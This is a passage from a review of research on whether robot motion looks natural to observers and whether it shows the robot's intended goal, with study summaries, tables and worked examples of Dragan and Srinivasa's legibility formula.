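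The researchers would then train a second model that included the missing family, using the same total number of comparisons, and test both models on new clips from that family. The difference between their results would show how much leaving the family out hurts performance. Comparing results on squats with results on walking would be less informative, because people may agree less about squats. Repeating the test with a description of the task or robot as an extra input would show whether context closes the gap between the models.

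## Do observers prefer the motion that movers' costs predict?

A robot that minimises the same cost function as human movers will look natural only if observers care about the same things as movers, and the evidence suggests that they partly do. People's perception of speed follows the regularities of human movement, and they tend to choose smoother robot motion. But when they judge whole-body robots, smoothness predicts their choices less well than how closely the robot matches a person's recorded motion, and a fall or a sliding foot can outweigh smoothness.

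### Uneven speed that looks even

People slow down on tight bends when they draw. In *Biological Movements Look Uniform*, Viviani and Stucchi (1992) tested whether this pattern affects what people see. In six experiments, a moving dot seemed to keep a constant speed only if it slowed down on bends as a drawing hand does. When its speed was constant, it looked very uneven, and seeing examples of true constant speed did not remove the illusion.

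The effect is large. On an ellipse 30 cm long and 10 cm wide, the radius of the curve is 45 cm along the flat sides and about 1.7 cm at the tips, a ratio of 27. By the cube-root rule for drawing, the hand should move three times as fast along the sides as around the tips. Viviani and Stucchi report that motion looked uniform even when its speed varied by more than 200%.

One possible explanation, unrelated to drawing, is that people see the ellipse as a tilted circle. From a distance, a dot moving around such a circle at constant speed would trace the same ellipse with the same changes in speed. Viviani and Stucchi conclude that this can't fully account for their results. Eye movements don't seem to explain the illusion either. In *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological motion*, Desperati and Stucchi (1995) had people adjust a dot's motion around an ellipse until its speed looked constant.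 The illusion was much the same whether people followed the dot or kept their eyes still.

Viviani and Stucchi take the illusion as evidence that the motor system influences perception, but people might instead have learned the pattern by watching other people's hands. Either way, a drawing robot's speed would have to be uneven to look steady. But the illusion isn't evidence for any particular cost, since any cost that predicts slowing on bends would fit. It also doesn't show that people like the motion, only that it looks steady to them.

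### Robots that move with minimum jerk

Huber, Rickert and colleagues compared minimum jerk with a standard industrial speed profile in *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks*. A robot arm handed six small wooden cubes, one at a time, to each of 12 people. In one condition, its gripper moved in a straight line with minimum jerk. In the other, each joint sped up and later slowed down at constant rates, so the gripper followed a curve. Movements took about 1.2 seconds in both conditions.

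The researchers measured the time between the robot's peak speed and the person's. It averaged 0.39 seconds with minimum jerk and 0.50 seconds with the industrial profile, and it decreased over successive handovers only with minimum jerk. People also felt safer with minimum jerk, but they did not rate it as more human-like.

These results are hard to credit to smoothness alone. The industrial profile also had a curved path, an arm that oscillated at the handover and a higher peak speed (1.46 m/s, against 0.97 m/s). A gripper that approaches 50% faster might well feel less safe, whatever its jerk. The reaction measure also depends on when the robot's speed peaks, so a new profile could change it even if people started moving at the same moment. Finally, the analysis covers only eight people, after Huber and colleagues excluded three who hesitated on the way to the cube and one whose sensor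 data were faulty.

Researchers can study observers without asking their opinion by measuring motor interference, the tendency of people's own movements to stray when they watch someone move in a different direction. Kupferberg, Glasauer and colleagues (2011), in *Biological Movement Increases Acceptance of Humanoid Robots as Human Partners*, had 25 people swing an arm up and down or from side to side while watching a video of a person or a humanoid robot. The robot moved with minimum jerk and repeated the same movement exactly. People's arms strayed more when the robot moved at right angles to them, and the researchers found no difference between the robot's effect and the person's.

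Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not ask people whether they accepted the robot, and the robot used only one speed profile. Kupferberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a humanoid disturbed people's movements when it replayed a recorded human movement, but not when it moved at constant speed.

A follow-up suggests that a human-like speed profile isn't enough. Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012), in *Moving Just Like You*, showed people a video of an industrial arm that moved with minimum jerk. In its usual position on a bench, the arm had no significant effect on their movements. When the researchers turned the video by 90 degrees, so that the joints lined up like those of a human arm, the robot disturbed people's movements about as much as a person did. The speed profile was the same in both orientations, so the effect of minimum jerk seems to depend on the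 body that performs it, though only ten people saw the turned video.

### Differences that people miss

Observers may not notice that one motion is more human than another. Rasch, Wachsmuth and König (2018), in *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover*, recorded people handing over objects and fitted a curve to the motion of each joint. In about half of the handovers, the giver drew the object in before extending the arm. The researchers reproduced the human motion on the humanoid robot Pepper and on a small industrial arm. They compared it with a simple motion in which each joint moved directly from its starting angle to its final one.

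Fifteen people watched both motions on both robots without knowing the purpose of the study, and ten of them noticed no difference on Pepper. The researchers then asked them to look for differences in the arm and joints and to decide which motion looked more human. This time, 13 of the 15 chose the human-derived motion on Pepper. Ten other people, who saw only the simple motion, still reported almost no difference after the same instructions. So the instructions seem to have helped people see a real difference rather than imagine one.

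The robot's body affected people's judgments more than its motion did. Of the 25 people, 24 initially thought Pepper moved more like a person than the industrial arm did. Pepper also felt safer, with an average rating of 4.3 against the arm's 3.6. The human-derived motion raised the average safety rating for the two robots only from 3.8 to 4.1.

Preference comparisons resemble the second part of this experiment, because people are asked to look closely at two motions and choose one. A reward model could therefore learn to reward differences that a robot's users would never notice. This does little harm unless the robot has to give up something useful, such as speed, to produce those differences.

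People's accounts of what they notice may also be unreliable. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, 21 people watched a simulated robot arm write the alphabet in upper and lower case, then rated from 1 to 5 how much various factors had influenced their judgements of human-likeness. Position averaged 3.71, the order of the movements 3.57, force 3.52 and speed only 2.81.

The handwriting study had little chance of revealing an effect of speed, so these ratings may not contradict the moving-dot experiments as they seem to. The robot had learned its timing from people, and nobody saw it write the same letters with robotic timing. People also judged the finished letter along with the motion, which probably made position more important. Speed may also influence people without their knowing it, since someone who sees a threefold change in speed as no change is unlikely to mention speed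 as a reason. To find out whether speed matters, researchers would have to vary it and see whether people's judgements change.

### Smoothness, falls and sliding feet

The HumanTracker data allow a more direct comparison between a mover's cost and observers' choices. The six expert judges compared 6,000 pairs of rollouts. Liu and colleagues mirrored these from left to right to get 12,000 pairs for developing their reward model, HumanScore. They tested how often HumanScore and several simpler measures matched the judges' choices. The table covers test pairs for which the judges had a clear preference. Guessing would match 50% of their choices.

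| Measure | Agreement with judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanScore | 91% | 87–94% |
| Error in the positions of body parts | 84% | 80–88% |
| Error in joint velocities | 84% | 80–88% |
| Error in joint angles | 80% | 76–85% |
| Accuracy of foot contacts | 79% | 74–84% |
| Average joint jerk | 72% | 68–77% |
| Average joint acceleration | 69% | 64–74% |

Jerk clearly helps predict the judges' choices, but it gets more than a quarter of them wrong. It predicted choices even less well in the MotionCritic study. The error measures, which compare the robot's motion with the human recording it was copying after that recording was adapted to the robot's body, generally did better than jerk. A robot builder might therefore do better to copy human motion than to minimise a single cost that may explain it. The comparison somewhat favours copying, though, because the robots' task was to follow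 the recording.

Jerk can't detect some obvious faults. For example, a foot that slides at a steady speed adds no jerk while it slides.

Errors in joint angles can mislead too. On movements that involve objects or the surroundings, the controller TWIST2 had smaller errors than SONIC, another controller (0.111 versus 0.128 radians). Yet TWIST2's average HumanScore was 28 out of 100, while SONIC's was 55. SONIC also completed more of the movements (98% versus 91%).

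HumanScore matched the judges better when its input included floor contact, especially for movements such as kneeling and rolling. It also matched them better with five seconds of motion than with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that observers often react to an event, such as a slide or a recovery, more than to any single pose.

Costs inferred from human movement would probably leave out many of these events. Healthy people rarely fall or slide their feet in a movement laboratory, so their recordings contain almost no evidence about how bad these faults are, but people who watch robots see these faults often. If this inference is right, a reward based on human costs will need extra penalties for mistakes that people seldom make.

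The judges' instructions ranked jitter first and naturalness last for robots that stayed upright, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret. Suppose one humanoid moves stiffly but without jitter, and another moves fluently with a slight tremor. The instructions favour the stiff one, but an observer without them might choose the fluent one. HumanScore therefore partly reflects the instructions, which may account for some of jerk's 72%. Researchers could measure this effect by asking other judges only which motion looks more natural.

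Each pair also received only one judgement, so nobody knows how often two judges would agree. If they agreed on about 90% of pairs, HumanScore would already predict a judge's choices as well as another judge could. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the simpler measures one at a time, so we don't know whether predicting observers' choices requires a neural network or whether a composite cost with terms for contact and balance would do nearly as well.

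Smoothness also seems to be fairly separate from other aspects of human-likeness. In *Towards Unifying Human Likeness*, Meixner, Carl and colleagues calculated eleven measures of human-likeness for two-handed tasks that they transferred from people to three humanoid robots. Measures based on similar ideas about posture tended to agree, but jerk was largely uncorrelated with the others. No observers rated these motions, but the result suggests a robot could move very smoothly while holding its elbow where no person would.

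None of these experiments isolates energy, which may affect observers' choices only through the shape of the path. The bar-reaching task of Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues suggests a test. Observers could choose between two robot arm movements with the same endpoint and duration, one along the sagging path that minimises only joint acceleration and the other along the arching path that also saves energy. If they chose the arch, they would favour a visible sign of saved energy without feeling the effort themselves.

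### Walking, jumping and the Motion Turing Test

While HumanTracker's judges compared robots with other robots, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, studied how far robots' motion is from people's. They collected 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots, covering 15 actions and 11 robot models. They converted every clip to the same plain digital human body so that nobody could recognise a robot by its appearance. Thirty people rated each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person). The table gives the average scores for six of the actions.

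| Action | People | Real humanoids | Simulated humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | Not reported |
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 | Not reported |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

The gap between people and real humanoids was smallest for dancing and walking and largest for jumping and boxing. A smoother speed profile would probably not make robots jump like people, because jumping needs a sudden push. A robot trained with a heavy penalty on jerk might barely leave the ground.

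People's scores also varied with the action, from 3.13 for skiing to 4.43 for jumping, although every clip showed a real person. A robot's score is therefore hard to interpret without the human score for the same action. A robot that scored 3 would nearly match people at skiing but would be well below them at jumping.

The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were far from the average and who also ranked the clips differently from the group. The other 25 still disagreed a good deal. Their ratings were typically about one point from the average, according to the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test*. Averaging over 25 people removes most of this noise, but it can't correct for the choice of raters, who were all university students or researchers aged 20 to 30.

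The conversion to a digital body is a more serious concern, because Li and colleagues used a pose estimator designed for people, which might hide some of a robot's stiffness or add distortions that look robotic. They compared four such programs on 50 robot videos, chose the most accurate and inspected the clips by hand, but they say minor errors remain.

The simulated clips suggest that poor control isn't the only reason for the robots' low scores. They came from recordings of human motion, which other researchers had adapted to a humanoid's body. Yet the simulated jumps averaged only 1.97, so adapting the motion or converting the video probably removed much of what made it look human.

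Scores for clips of people imitating robots partly overlapped with the robots' scores, and some matched pairs of dance clips scored almost the same. A low score therefore means only that people don't usually move that way, though they may be able to.

Robots are also improving. When Li and colleagues tested XPeng's IRON, a humanoid released in November 2025 that was not in their dataset, its average rating was 4.36, higher than people's average for walking. However, the raters judged only whether its motion looked human, not whether they liked it.

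### Should robots move like people?

The people in the handwriting study mildly favoured human-like robots. On average, they rated their preference for human-like behaviour at 3.76 out of 5, but its effect on their trust at only 3.24. There are also reasons not to make robots as human-like as possible.

People may wrongly assume that a robot that moves like a person has other human abilities. Someone might hand a full cup of tea to a robot that reaches fluently, expecting it to notice the liquid and keep the cup level. Kupferberg and colleagues start from the idea that people apply their experience of other people to humanoids. If so, human-like motion will help people predict what a robot will do if it also behaves like a person in other ways, but will mislead them otherwise.

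None of the robot motion experiments described here measured what abilities people think a robot has. The closest evidence concerns safety. In the experiment by Rasch and colleagues, people felt safer with the industrial arm when it used the human-derived motion (3.80, against 3.33), although the machine was the same. This effect is useful if the arm is safe, but it could make people too relaxed around a dangerous one. Researchers could test whether motion style also misleads people about a robot's abilities by showing them one robot moving in two styles and asking what it can do.

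People might also mistake a robot for a person. *I-Robot* argues that ordinary clothing is often enough to make a humanoid look human, so somebody could use one to fake an alibi on surveillance footage. The paper presents this as a risk and describes no actual case. A guard glancing at a distant figure in a coat sees much less than a rater who spends a minute on each clip, so the low scores in the Motion Turing Test don't show that such a mistake is unlikely.

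*I-Robot* presents a detector that distinguishes people from humanoids by how their poses change over time, built with data from 38 humanoid models. A reward for human-likeness would tend to undermine such a detector. An adversarial motion prior already trains a character to move so that a neural network can't distinguish its motion from that of recorded people, and robots trained this way would gradually lose the differences that the detector needs.

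Robot builders can avoid part of this problem by asking observers how natural a motion looks instead of how human-like it looks. A humanoid with heavy legs could then score well for a steady walk that suits its body, even if no person walks that way.

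## Does natural motion also show what a robot intends?

Natural motion shows what a robot intends only if people would expect a different motion for every other goal. The straight reach for the green object leaves the goal unclear for much of the way, because people would expect a similar motion toward the red one. To show its goal sooner, the robot has to move less naturally, and choosing that motion requires knowing what observers expect.

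### Inferring the goal from part of a reach

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, introduced the formal account that later studies build on. They assume that observers see the robot as noisily optimal, where the cost is the observer's idea of what the robot minimises. The probability of a goal G, given the path so far, is then approximately:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) e^(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) / Z

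S is the starting point and Q is the hand's current position. V_G(S) and V_G(Q) are the lowest costs of reaching G from those points. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals sum to one. The exponent is the robot's progress towards G, measured in cost, so the observer favours the goal towards which the robot has made the most progress.

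Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), in metres, and could be heading for an object on the left at (−0.3, 1) or one on the right at (0.3, 1). The observer thinks both are equally likely and that the robot's cost is 10 units per metre of path. The hand is heading for the right object. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.15, 0.5), it is 0.52 m from the right object and 0.67 m from the left one. The remaining costs differ by 1.5, so the observer's probability that the hand is heading for the right object is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. If the hand swings out to (0.35, 0.5) instead, the probability is 0.96.

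| Share of the time elapsed | Straight path | Path through (0.35, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The legibility score is a weighted average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest T − t, for example, where T is the duration. Using only the three moments in the table, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the straight path scores 0.75 while the swing scores 0.87.

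The swing also makes the path 7 cm longer, which adds 0.69 to its cost. Dragan and Srinivasa define the predictability of a path as e^−C, where C is its cost, so the path with the swing is half as predictable as the straight path.

This conflict disappears when the goals are far apart. If the objects were at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the probability of the intended object would reach 0.98 a quarter of the way along the straight path, so exaggerating the motion would add almost nothing. The conflict also disappears when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour.

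### How far a robot can exaggerate

The legibility score alone would let a robot exaggerate its motion without limit. If the hand swung a metre to the right, the probability halfway would rise from 0.96 to 0.995, but the path would be nearly twice as long as the straight one. The score doesn't penalize the extra length because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out, so the score depends on where the hand is, not how it got there. A real observer might conclude that the robot was broken or after something else.

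*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits the search to paths whose cost is at most β. In the example, a β of 12 would allow a path of up to 1.2 m, so the hand could swing about 45 cm to the right.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven values of β on 297 people, who watched a slow video of a dot and stopped it as soon as they knew its goal. A score that combined speed and accuracy rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected the score to fall for very large swings, but many people stopped those videos almost at once, so it provided little information about the middle of the movement.

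The researchers then showed the first half of the movement to 90 other people. Viewers were more confident and accurate at a β of 40 than with either the straight path or the largest swing, at a β of 320. Those who saw the largest swing were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal, an option the formula leaves out.

### The cost that observers attribute to the robot

People seem to agree that a dot should move in a straight line, but they agree much less about how a robot arm should move. In the original experiment, 432 people watched a dot, a person, or a two-armed robot called HERB reach for one of two objects that stood close together. Some drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video once they knew the goal.

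Exaggerated reaches were easier to read, with an average score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for direct reaches and the 2.5 expected from random guessing. But people rated direct reaches as closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This difference in ratings held for the dot but not for HERB. It apparently also held for the person, although the paper prints a p-value of 0.28 there, which may be a misprint for 0.028.

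Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what path they expected HERB to take, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the cost function they had assumed was not the one people expected, and that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer.

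HERB's exaggerated reach was easier to read than its direct one, even though the cost function was wrong. A worse mismatch could make people misread the robot, though this is an inference from the formula and none of the studies tests it. Suppose observers believe that the arm has to get its elbow round a lamp to reach the left object, and that the best route for this passes through (0.35, 0.5). At that point, the hand has made 6.1 units of progress towards the left object and 5.4 towards the right one. The probability of the right object is then 0.33 instead of 0.96, so the exaggerated reach leads observers to expect the left object when the robot is reaching for the right one.

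Legibility also depends on the scale of the cost. If observers assume a cost of 2 units per metre instead of 10, then halfway along the path they give the right object a probability of only 0.57 on the straight path and 0.65 on the swing. Changing the scale doesn't change which path is best, so a researcher can't learn the scale from perfectly efficient movements. It describes how strictly observers expect the robot to be efficient, so it can only come from them.

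For observers who expect human-like motion, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest borrowing a cost function from biomechanics, citing Flash and Hogan's work on jerk. Legible motion would then be subject to the same doubts about whether anyone can recover a human cost function and whether it holds for a robot's body. Another option is to infer the cost function from movements the observer demonstrates. In *Trajectory Optimization for Predictable and Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa leave learning the cost function and fitting it to each user as future work.

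Robot builders could also try to familiarize observers with the robot's motion. In preliminary work, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people learned to anticipate a robot's motion after seeing it for a while, but that this learning was severely limited, especially when the motion was less natural.

### How people signal to a partner

People exaggerate their movements to help a partner. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) seated 14 people in pairs, each with a bottle-shaped object, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. The two had to grasp their objects at the same moment, and earned more money the more often they succeeded. In each trial, one person heard a tone that specified whether to grasp the top or the bottom. The other heard only "same" or "opposite" and had to work out the partner's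 target by watching. The pairs could not talk, and nobody told them that one was leading.

The leaders nevertheless exaggerated their movements and varied them less. They raised the hand's path when reaching for the top and lowered it when reaching for the bottom (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013, *Human Sensorimotor Communication*). Followers tended to imitate the leader even when they were supposed to do the opposite.

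Pezzulo and colleagues report that leaders' paths differed from followers' paths and also from those in a baseline condition where nobody needed to signal. The baseline comparison matters because unsure followers might have aimed for the middle, which would make leaders' paths look exaggerated next to theirs.

Pezzulo and colleagues explain this signalling as a trade-off between the penalty for departing from one's usual movement and the benefit of helping a partner recognise what one intends. In the example with two objects, the swing adds a penalty of 0.69 units and raises the probability of the right object at the halfway point by 0.14. If a person valued their partner's certainty at 5 units, the benefit would be 0.71, just enough to justify the swing. If nobody was watching, the swing would have no such benefit, and the same person would go straight.

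A model with signalling fitted the leaders' recorded movements much better than one without it, and it fitted best when the amount of signalling varied during the reach. Leaders may signal less once the partner has understood, or they may need to be more accurate near the end. However, the model could use a different amount of signalling at each moment, which makes a close fit less impressive. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain how people choose how much to signal. The theory also penalizes movements by their distance from the usual one and leaves out muscles and effort.

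Signalling may also build up over repeated attempts. In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) found that leaders used past interactions to shape their signals, and that signalling improved the pair's later performance.

If this account is right, the cost of a reach depends on what a partner needs to know. Inverse optimal control without a term for the partner's understanding might attribute a leader's raised hand to a bodily cost, such as a preference for bending the elbow. A robot that learned from recordings of people working alone would have no examples of signalling to copy. Both points are inferences from the theory. They also suggest that an exaggerated reach can be natural, since people make such reaches without instruction when a partner needs them.

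### Showing users what a robot has understood

Dragan and Srinivasa's observers only watched the robot, but people who work with a robot also have to act on what they infer. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical collaboration task and increased trust or comfort. More recent studies suggest that the benefit depends on what the person needs to know.

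In shared control, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses the person's goal and helps. The user knows the goal already, but not whether the robot has guessed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, therefore make the robot exaggerate towards the goal it has inferred. At each moment, it chooses the action with the highest value of:

λL + Q

Q rewards getting close to the inferred goal. L is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a person would make this movement for the inferred goal to the probability that they would make it for the most easily confused alternative. The weight λ sets how much legibility matters, and when λ is zero the robot takes the direct path.

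Twenty people first steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Each trial paused halfway through, and participants were asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Felt understood | Identified the inferred target | Collaboration rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
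| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

Without the legibility term, people identified the robot's target little better than by guessing. Raising the term's weight from 5 to 10 barely improved their accuracy, and some people found the robot too assertive at 10.

Fifteen people then used a game controller to steer a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their average control effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but the reaches took 12% longer (11.1 seconds, against 9.9). In the simulation, effort was an average over each trial. If the same is true for the arm, total effort fell by only about 18%, because people steered less hard but for longer.

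Neither experiment tested a robot that was confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that users might find such a robot's mistake harder to ignore, because it would exaggerate its motion towards the wrong object and take more control. But the exaggeration might also help the user notice the mistake sooner.

### Passing people in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway mostly needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five controllers:

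- **Destination:** signals which end of the hallway the robot is heading for
- **Fixed side:** signals a randomly chosen passing side
- **Adaptive side:** signals the side that the person seems less likely to take
- **Social momentum:** reinforces the way of passing that is already emerging from both paths
- **No signal:** simply makes progress and avoids collisions

The table shows how long before the closest point the two were already on course to pass comfortably, with at least 0.8 m between their centres. It also shows the robot's share of the avoidance and people's ratings of its competence.

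| Controller | Clear course before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

Signalling the destination did not help, because a robot driving straight down a hallway already makes its destination obvious. Its motion was predictable and legible in the formal sense, but people still didn't know how to get past it. One person said the robot "took the same path I was moving".

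The benefit of signalling a side does not seem to come only from following local custom. People and robots passed each other on one particular side in 69% of encounters. The fixed-side controller chose its side at random, so it often went against this custom, yet it still produced a clear course much earlier than no signal did. However, Goyal and colleagues added the timing analysis after the experiment. When they asked people how quickly they could tell where the robot would go, the answers did not differ significantly between controllers.

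A second group of 45 people encountered the robot using three of the controllers while they listened to a passage and answered questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the controllers no longer differed significantly. But a clear course still emerged earlier with social momentum (2.35 seconds) and the adaptive side (1.78 seconds) than with no signal (0.81 seconds), and people changed speed less abruptly when the robot used social momentum than when it gave no signal.

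These results don't establish that distraction changes the effect of legible motion, despite the paper's title. A difference can be significant in one group but not in another and still be about the same size in both. A direct test found no evidence that distraction altered the effect of any controller.

The formula predicts that signalling helps distracted people less. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the cost by a number that grows as people pay less attention. In the example with two objects, dividing by 5 lowers the cost from 10 units per metre to 2, and the benefit of the swing halfway falls from 0.14 to 0.08. The hallway study may have been too small to detect such a drop.

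### Legible motion and corrections

In their 2025 experiment with coloured shapes, Wang and colleagues tested whether people who can tell early where a robot is going also correct it earlier. The arm moved directly, legibly or in a deliberately misleading way. The researchers found no evidence that legible motion made corrections earlier or more accurate. With the competent robot, for example, the first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds for legible motion and 13.5 seconds for direct motion.

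Legibility did affect how informative a correction was. People who pushed harder generally made more precise corrections, but when the robot was incompetent, this link was weaker for legible motion than for direct motion. An algorithm that treated effort as a sign of precision would therefore have been less reliable for legible motion.

Each combination of competence and motion style had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The robot's mistakes may also have been a kind that legible motion can't reveal. In half of its planned failures, the arm would have missed the holes and put the shape down near the correct one. Exaggerating the motion away from the other holes can't show that a shape will land slightly to one side of the right hole.

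### Learning from guesses or keeping legibility separate

One remedy for a wrong cost function is to learn legibility from observers' actual guesses. Researchers would show people clips that stop partway through a motion, ask them to name the goal, and train a model to predict their answers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that learned legibility from data using reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

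This approach needs clips that stop at many different moments, show many arrangements of objects and feature the robot that people will meet. Some clips should show overly exaggerated motion, and people should be able to answer "neither", or the model will repeat the formula's mistake. Researchers must also ask about the right intention, which in a hallway would be the side on which the robot plans to pass.

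But we can learn little from people's guesses about how natural a motion is. Under the formula, a smooth path and a jerky path to the same point lead to the same guess, because the term for the path so far cancels out. A robot that maximised only the accuracy of people's guesses could therefore jerk its hand to the side without penalty.

The other remedy is to keep legibility as a separate term, so that the robot maximises a naturalness reward plus λ times a legibility score. Liu et al. and Goyal et al. both use a separate legibility term, but they add it to a measure of task performance, not naturalness.

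Without this separation, a learned reward might mix the two qualities differently depending on what the judges know. This is an inference, but the two-object example illustrates it. If judges know that the robot is reaching for the object on the right and prefer the motion they expect, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that 67% will choose the straight path over the swing. The reward model would then learn to penalise the exaggeration that helps people who don't know the goal. If the judges don't know the goal, some might choose the swing because it is clearer, and their choices would not show whether they found it clear or natural.

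A separate term needs a list of the goals observers have in mind, a model of how they guess which one the robot is pursuing, and a weight. It should probably also have a limit like β. A single weight probably won't suit every situation, because the best setting depends on how ambiguous the scene is and how much delay people will accept. A designer can switch the term off when nobody is watching, or reduce it once a partner has understood, as human leaders may do.

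The remedies work better together, because observers' guesses can supply the model that a separate legibility term needs. Researchers could test the combination by keeping one robot's naturalness reward fixed and comparing two versions of the legibility term, one based on an assumed cost function and the other on recorded guesses. New observers would guess the robot's goal from partial clips, and a different group, who knew the goal, would judge how natural the full motion looked.
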